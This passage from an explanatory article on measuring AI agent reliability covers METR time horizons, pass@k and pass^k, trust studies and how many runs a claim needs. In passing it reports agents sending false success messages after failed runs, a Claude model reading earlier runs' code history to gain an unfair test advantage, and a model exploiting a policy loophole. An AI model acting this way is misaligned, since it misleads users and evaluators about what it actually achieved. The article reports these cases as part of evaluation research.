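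METR adds that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, agents scored much lower when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

Misreadings of precision affect the news most. Kwa has "no idea" whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. But according to The Star, OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's scores, and Sky reported that markets were moving on small changes in AI assessments.

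Kwa doesn't think a horizon of several years has a settled meaning. It could describe an AI that can replace a person on a three-year project if it gets the usual feedback from a manager, or one that can do so without feedback. None of METR's tasks at the time involved going back and forth with a person, so there was no way to tell from the data which meaning applied.

METR is partly responsible for the confusion because it chose to label the axis in hours, which readers naturally take to mean working time. But Kwa's post and METR's questions page are unusually frank, and a journalist who read either would have avoided most of the mistakes above.

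### What experiments show about readers and users

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how people interpret a pass@k score or a 50% time horizon. The nearest evidence comes from studies of simpler accuracy figures and single answers.

*Stating a machine's accuracy can raise trust in it even when that accuracy is no better than chance.* In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants tried to tell deceptive texts from genuine ones with the help of a machine's prediction. Some saw only the prediction, some were also told that the machine was 87% accurate, and others were told a lower figure. Trust generally fell as the stated accuracy fell, but participants who were told the machine was 50% accurate, the same as guessing between two labels, still trusted it more than those who saw no accuracy figure.

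The effect almost disappeared when the researchers added a frequency explanation, which restates a percentage as a number of cases. A stated accuracy of 50% then had almost the same effect as stating no accuracy. Sky's explanation that the AIs "fail as often as they succeed" is similar, so it may help readers more than the percentage alone.

In a later experiment on the same kind of judgement, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), giving participants guidelines and a statement of the machine's accuracy did not significantly increase their trust. So the effect of an accuracy figure seems to depend on how the researchers present it. Participants did trust correct predictions more than incorrect ones, so they weren't simply following the machine.

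Neither result applies neatly to agents. A 50% success rate at a 12-hour programming task is remarkable, because guessing would never work. Readers may be right to trust the agent more after hearing that figure, as long as they still check the result.

People can also misjudge AI tools that they use for their own work. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, software developers estimated that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had worked 19% slower. The Star reports that a follow-up in early 2026 put the real effect at a speedup of about 20%. The tools had improved by then, but the developers in the first trial had still got the direction of the effect wrong.

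People face a related problem when they see an AI answer one question and have to guess how it will do on another. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 such guesses across 79 tasks from MMLU and BIG-Bench, two broad collections of test questions. The guesses followed patterns consistent enough for a language-processing program to predict them.

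When mistakes mattered a lot, these guesses could produce the reversal described earlier, in which models such as GPT-4 did worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. Readers of launch announcements also have to generalise from a few exceptional successes. Someone who reads that Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours may well expect it to handle a spreadsheet without errors. But the experiment tested single questions, so we don't know how far people generalise from a whole project.

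Users also have to judge answers they can't check, and the wording affects how confident they are in them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in the answers of three language models with the models' internal confidence. In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, the researchers matched the type of explanation to the model's confidence in its answer.

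With matched explanations, people's confidence came closer to the models' actual accuracy for all three models, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for the second improvement was very strong in two of the three versions of the experiment (Bayes factors above 100) and moderate in the other (6.48). A Bayes factor of 100 means that the data are 100 times more likely if the effect is real than if it isn't. It doesn't measure the size of the improvement. People's confidence generally remained less well calibrated than the models' own.

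This makes the false completion messages in earlier experiments more worrying. When an agent reports success after a failed run, its message reads the same as it would after a successful one, so users lose a signal they have been shown to use.

An experiment on how users read pass@k or time horizons could reuse most of the method from *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026). In that study, participants estimate the AI's accuracy from 0 to 100 before and after every trial, and choose each time whether to do the task themselves or delegate it. Researchers could show one group a pass@5 of 99% and another a pass@1 of 60% for the same agent, such as agent A, and see which group delegates too much.

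### Why sceptical readers also went wrong

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the public underestimated AI progress, even though the missing qualifiers mostly make agents look more dependable than they are. The public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, since what they predicted within six months tended to happen in six to 18.

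| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics problems: 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming: 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon: 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue: $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
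| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem: about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were above average but still far too low. The horizon result is uncertain because it depends on Mythos Preview's estimate of 3.1 hours, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours. But later models have almost certainly passed 3 hours, and Todd's forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year looks about right.

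Not every forecast was too low. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and that Todd's own median forecast for revenue from leading AI models, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. Forecasters who looked only one year ahead did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in a survey was 40% for FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%. The median forecast was 20 points too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and was 60% for OSWorld, which tests desktop tasks. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best score was 66.3%, but later updated the score to 72.6%. These misses were again on the low side, but much smaller than most in Todd's review.

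Todd traces part of the error to a misreading of benchmark scores. Suppose a model goes from 2% to 4% on a hard benchmark in a year. Someone who sees a gain of two points expects 6% the next year, while someone who sees a doubling expects 8%, then 16% the year after. When models still score near zero on a benchmark, expecting a doubling has predicted later scores much better.

Readers who extend their scepticism about individual figures to the trend can therefore make bad forecasts. Marcus was right that a 50% horizon does not show that a model works dependably. But he also dismissed as "pure fantasy" a prediction by Eric Schmidt, Google's former head, that AI would soon make the kind of progress in mathematics it has now made. Even METR's cautious forecast was too slow. In January 2026, Kwa stood by the long-run trend, which pointed to a one-month horizon in 2030. At the more recent pace,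 models would reach that horizon in spring 2027.

Naam and Todd assess different aspects of *AI 2027*, so their conclusions are compatible. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts because overall progress, including revenue, has been 70% to 90% as fast as it described. Naam looks at the length of delegated tasks and finds that the scenario's 80% horizons are more than 100 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and Google.

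A gap in length matters less for forecasts if it closes quickly. Naam's 33-fold gap between estimated METR horizons and OpenAI's real work is about five doublings. If real work followed the same path later, it would lag by 18 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or by a little over two years at the five-month doubling time estimated above for OpenAI's internal 50% horizon. Naam thinks the gap is widening instead, because OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than METR's. If so, adding a fixed delay to METR's chart would not give a good forecast of when people can delegate work without supervision.

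The trend on METR's own tasks is better supported, since the doubling time barely changed in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled contractors, though, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and the chart would understate how fast horizons have grown. This possible bias is still untested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check it.

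## Choosing and reporting a success figure for a given use

Someone deciding whether to delegate work to an agent can narrow down the useful figures by asking whether they can easily check a result, whether they can undo a failed attempt, and whether anyone reviews the result before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide for developers, recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that must be consistent. It says that pass@1 is often the figure of interest for coding.

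| Use | Cheap check? | Can someone undo a failure? | Review before it takes effect? | Figures to look at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof search with a proof checker | Yes | Nothing to undo | Yes, by the checker | Pass@k for the k the user can afford, cost per proof |
| Coding assistant | Partly, with tests | Usually | Yes, by a programmer | Pass@1, time per review |
| Refund agent working alone | No | Often not | No | Pass@1 on refund tasks, pass^k, severity of failures |

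### Proof search

A single proof that passes a proof checker settles the theorem, so a user with a checker should look at pass@k, with k set to the number of attempts they can pay for. An agent with a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt looks useless by pass@1, but if its attempts are independent, it has a 95% chance of finding a proof within 300 of them. At $1 per attempt, a proof costs $100 on average. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that a single correct output from an agent proves nothing, which is too sweeping when a checker can confirm that the output is correct.

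If the agent cannot prove a particular theorem, more attempts only add to the cost. The user therefore also needs to know the share of theorems on which the agent never succeeded. According to Anthropic, when a leading model fails a benchmark task 100 times out of 100, the task is usually broken. In proof search, the formal statement may be wrong, which is worth checking before paying for more attempts.

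### A coding assistant

A programmer who reviews every change pays for failures in reading time. Take the one-hour tasks from the earlier cost example, with a 10-minute review, and suppose the programmer does any rejected task by hand. If reviews catch every failure, the agent saves time once its pass@1 exceeds 10/60, or 17%. If reviews miss one bad change in ten, and each missed one takes 300 minutes to repair later, the expected time per task is

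$$10+(1-p)\,(0.9\times 60+0.1\times 300)=10+84\,(1-p)\ \text{minutes}$$

This is less than an hour when p is above about 40%. Rabanser and colleagues credit human review for the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. They write that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

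To decide whether to ask for a second attempt after rejecting the first, the programmer needs to know how success rates vary between tasks, which pass@1 doesn't show. With either agent A or agent B, a task takes 34 minutes on average if the programmer never retries and catches every failure in review. Allowing one retry cuts this to about 24 minutes with agent A but raises it to 38 with agent B, which fails the same tasks again.

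### An unattended refund agent

When a refund agent works alone, nobody catches its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues describe one that approves the same request on three of five attempts and denies it on the other two. Customers with identical cases would get different answers, which could damage the company's reputation and expose it to legal claims. Pass^k reflects this inconsistency, while pass@1 gives the expected number of failures. With a pass@1 of 99%, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a month would get 100 wrong on average. Pass@k isn't useful here, because the company would have to notice a failure before it could retry.

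The company should look for success figures for its own kind of work. On the Thinkingbox business tasks, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69% of runs in retail but only 8% in car insurance. Kimi-K3 had the best retail score, 82%, but scored 41% on IT support for an online bank's staff.

Some failures also do more harm than others. In 43% of the failed runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent made a change the task didn't call for, and in 25% it left out a required one. A customer who doesn't get a refund will probably complain, but one who gets an extra refund may not. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent checks that it verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and sent a confirmation. A company could enforce the same limit in the live product and pass requests for larger refunds to a person, which would cap the loss from any one mistake.

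### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose the company wants to say that its agent succeeds at least 99% of the time. An agent with success rate p gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability pⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest success rate that n clean runs support with 95% confidence:

$$p^{\,n}=0.05\;\Longrightarrow\;p=0.05^{1/n},\qquad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p}$$

Five clean runs support only "at least 55%". A claim of 99% takes 299 clean runs, or 473 runs if one of them fails.

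| Claim, with 95% confidence | Runs needed if none fails | Runs needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

For high success rates, a handy approximation for the middle column is 3 divided by the failure rate the company can accept.

An agent that is better than the claim will often fail this test. One that succeeds 99.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of 299 clean runs in a row. The company should plan for more runs and allow a few failures, and it should set both numbers before it starts. It also can't keep repeating the test until it gets a clean batch, because an agent with a success rate of exactly 99% has about a 40% chance of producing at least one clean batch in ten.

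Estimating an average success rate takes fewer runs unless the margin of error has to be narrow. For an agent that succeeds about 60% of the time, one run on each of 90 tasks gives a margin of about 10 percentage points either way. A margin of 5 points takes about 370 tasks, and 2 points takes about 2,300.

These calculations assume independent runs. Anthropic advises starting each run in a clean environment, because leftovers from one run can affect the next. In some of its internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes from earlier runs. A shortage of memory on the test computer can also make many runs fail together.

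### Why more runs can't replace more tasks

If the company runs one refund request 299 times without a failure, it can claim 99% for that request only. Agent B would pass such a test on task 3 and fail every run of task 7. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of an average score as an estimate of performance on new tasks. With M tasks and n runs of each, it is

$$\frac{\text{variance of success rates between tasks}}{M}+\frac{\text{average of }p(1-p)}{M\,n}$$

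Running each task more times reduces the error from variation between runs, but not the error from having a limited number of tasks. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 different tasks would have given 2.5 points, which is far too low. The 400 runs gave about as much precision as single runs on 46 different tasks.

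Repeats can add even less for real coding agents, because most of the variance in their results lies between tasks. With the variance shares that Srinivasan and colleagues found, unlimited runs at one task are worth no more for estimating the average than single runs at 1.2 to 1.4 tasks. A team that has 300 runs available and cares only about the average should run 300 different tasks once each. To measure consistency as well, it could run 100 tasks three times each. A company that wants an agent for one recurring job, such as a monthly report, should test the agent on that job repeatedly, using different months' data.

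Anthropic calls 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures "a great start". That is sensible early in development, when most changes have large effects, but even an agent that succeeds in one run of each of 50 tasks supports only a claim of at least 94% success. After launch, customers' requests provide the varied tasks. If the company using the agent audits 300 randomly chosen refunds each month and finds no mistakes, it can claim at least 99% success for that month's requests.

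### What to report

A report that supports a decision to delegate should include:

- the average success rate over several runs, with the number of tasks and runs and an interval that allows for the choice of tasks
- pass^k for several values of k, plus pass@k if something can pick out the successful attempt
- how many tasks the agent completed always, sometimes and never, or preferably the count for every task
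- how many attempts went into each submitted result, and what chose between them
- the cost per run and per completed task
- time horizons at 50% and 80% success, with intervals, if the tasks vary enough in length.

Here is such a report for agents A and B, using the five runs per task from the first table and an invented price of $2 per run:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average (10 tasks, 5 runs each) | 60% | 60% |
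| Rough 95% interval for similar new tasks | 43% to 77% | 23% to 97% |
| Pass^2, pass^3, pass^5 | 36%, 22%, 10% | 60%, 60%, 60% |
| Pass@5 | 100% | 60% |
| Tasks completed always, sometimes, never | 1, 9, 0 | 6, 0, 4 |
| Attempts per submitted result | 1, no selection | 1, no selection |
| Cost per completed task, one attempt | $3.33 | $3.33 |
| Cost per completed task, up to five attempts with a checker | $3.40 | $8.67 |
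| Time horizons | None, as all tasks take an hour | None, as all tasks take an hour |

A user with a proof checker should choose agent A, which completes every task within five attempts. Agent B would need more attempts, because it would use all five on each of the four tasks it can't do. For recurring work, agent B is better once the user knows which six tasks it can do, but neither agent should handle refunds without supervision.

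Li and colleagues come close to this template with their Thinkingbox results. Claude Opus 5's average of 66.5% has an interval of 62.8% to 70.2%, even after 10,140 runs, because there are only 507 tasks. GPT-5.4's interval overlaps with it almost entirely. Li and colleagues also report token use, which works out to roughly 290,000 tokens per retail run for Opus 5 and 115,000 for GPT-5.4. Opus 5 scored 4 points higher on the retail tasks, so a buyer would want to compare prices.

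Results for individual tasks can also show which tasks an update has made worse. Milletarì and Kundu compared an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, before and after reinforcement learning on the Thinkingbox tasks. Its average success rate rose from about 52% to 61%, and it improved on 291 tasks but got worse on 126. Only 164 of these changes were statistically significant, so many of them may be due to chance. Pass@20 barely changed while pass^20 rose, which suggests that the training mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already do.

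### Guidance and current practice

Researchers largely agree on what to publish. Milletarì and Kundu and Bjarnason and colleagues all recommend reporting the average, pass@k and pass^k. Milletarì and Kundu also recommend reporting the uncertainty in these figures and enough detail on individual tasks to reveal setbacks.

Anthropic's guide oversimplifies when it says that pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k falls to 0% by ten attempts. This is true of agent A, but not of agents like B or GPT-6 Astra, which complete some tasks every time and never complete others.

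The guide is more useful on faulty grading, which no interval would reveal. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. Fixing the faults and using a less restrictive scaffold raised the score to 95%. Anthropic therefore doesn't take a score at face value until someone has read some of the runs.

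Princeton's dashboard shows how to publish consistency, robustness and predictability next to accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to live use. They also recommend repeating the tests periodically, because databases and tools change.

Most published scores fall well short of this. *The test your agent never took*, a post by LayerLens, which sells evaluation software, cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks that found only 16% included any statistical test of their scores. Bjarnason and colleagues note that papers on agents rarely state how many runs they used.

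LayerLens also compared two runs of one model, Qwen3.7 Max, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The scores were close, at 70.6% and 72.8%, but 53 tasks passed in one run and failed in the other. The model solved 66.4% of tasks both times and 77% at least once. Timeouts or unreliable tests may have caused some of these differences. LayerLens suggests three to five runs to separate stable tasks from "coin flips". That many runs will reveal inconsistency in most tasks with a 50% success rate but miss it in many with a 90% rate.

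Regulators leave the choice of figures to companies. El Filali and Bedar point out that the EU's AI Act requires some developers to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods but doesn't specify which ones. The risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, calls for documented tests and metrics but doesn't define what would be sufficient.

### The costs of fuller reporting

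Repeated runs are expensive for researchers. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.6 billion tokens for 60,000 runs, or about 426,000 per run, and acknowledge the burden on academic groups. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per FrontierCode task. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $2,000, which a company about to automate its refunds can easily afford, but comparing 18 models with 300 runs each would cost about $36,000.

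For long tasks, preparing the tasks may cost more than running the agent on them. If each of 300 tasks takes a person 40 hours, timing one person on each would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. Most benchmarks therefore cannot support a claim of 99% success on week-long tasks, and audits of real work are a more practical source of evidence.

Publishing more figures gives companies more chances to pick a flattering one. On Thinkingbox, GPT-5.4 beats Astra on pass@1 but loses to it on pass^20, so an advertisement for either could be accurate and still mislead. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures, and that companies could use good scores to justify deploying an agent too early. If developers publish results for every task, outsiders can at least calculate the figures that an advertisement leaves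 out.

Readers may also ignore the extra figures, just as many news reports ignore METR's intervals. So a report should begin with the one figure that matters most for the intended use, in plain words. For the refund agent, that might be "The agent gets about one request in 100 wrong, and nobody checks its work."

Consistency can also be the wrong goal. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time, which would score well on consistency but be of little use. In proof search, varying the attempts makes the next one more likely to succeed.

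Even where outcomes should be consistent, the steps can vary. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. On one τ²-bench task, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and failed the test, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. The airline might well object to that solution. Rabanser and colleagues note that varying sequences make compliance harder to check, so companies that have to audit their agents also have a reason to prefer similar steps on every run.
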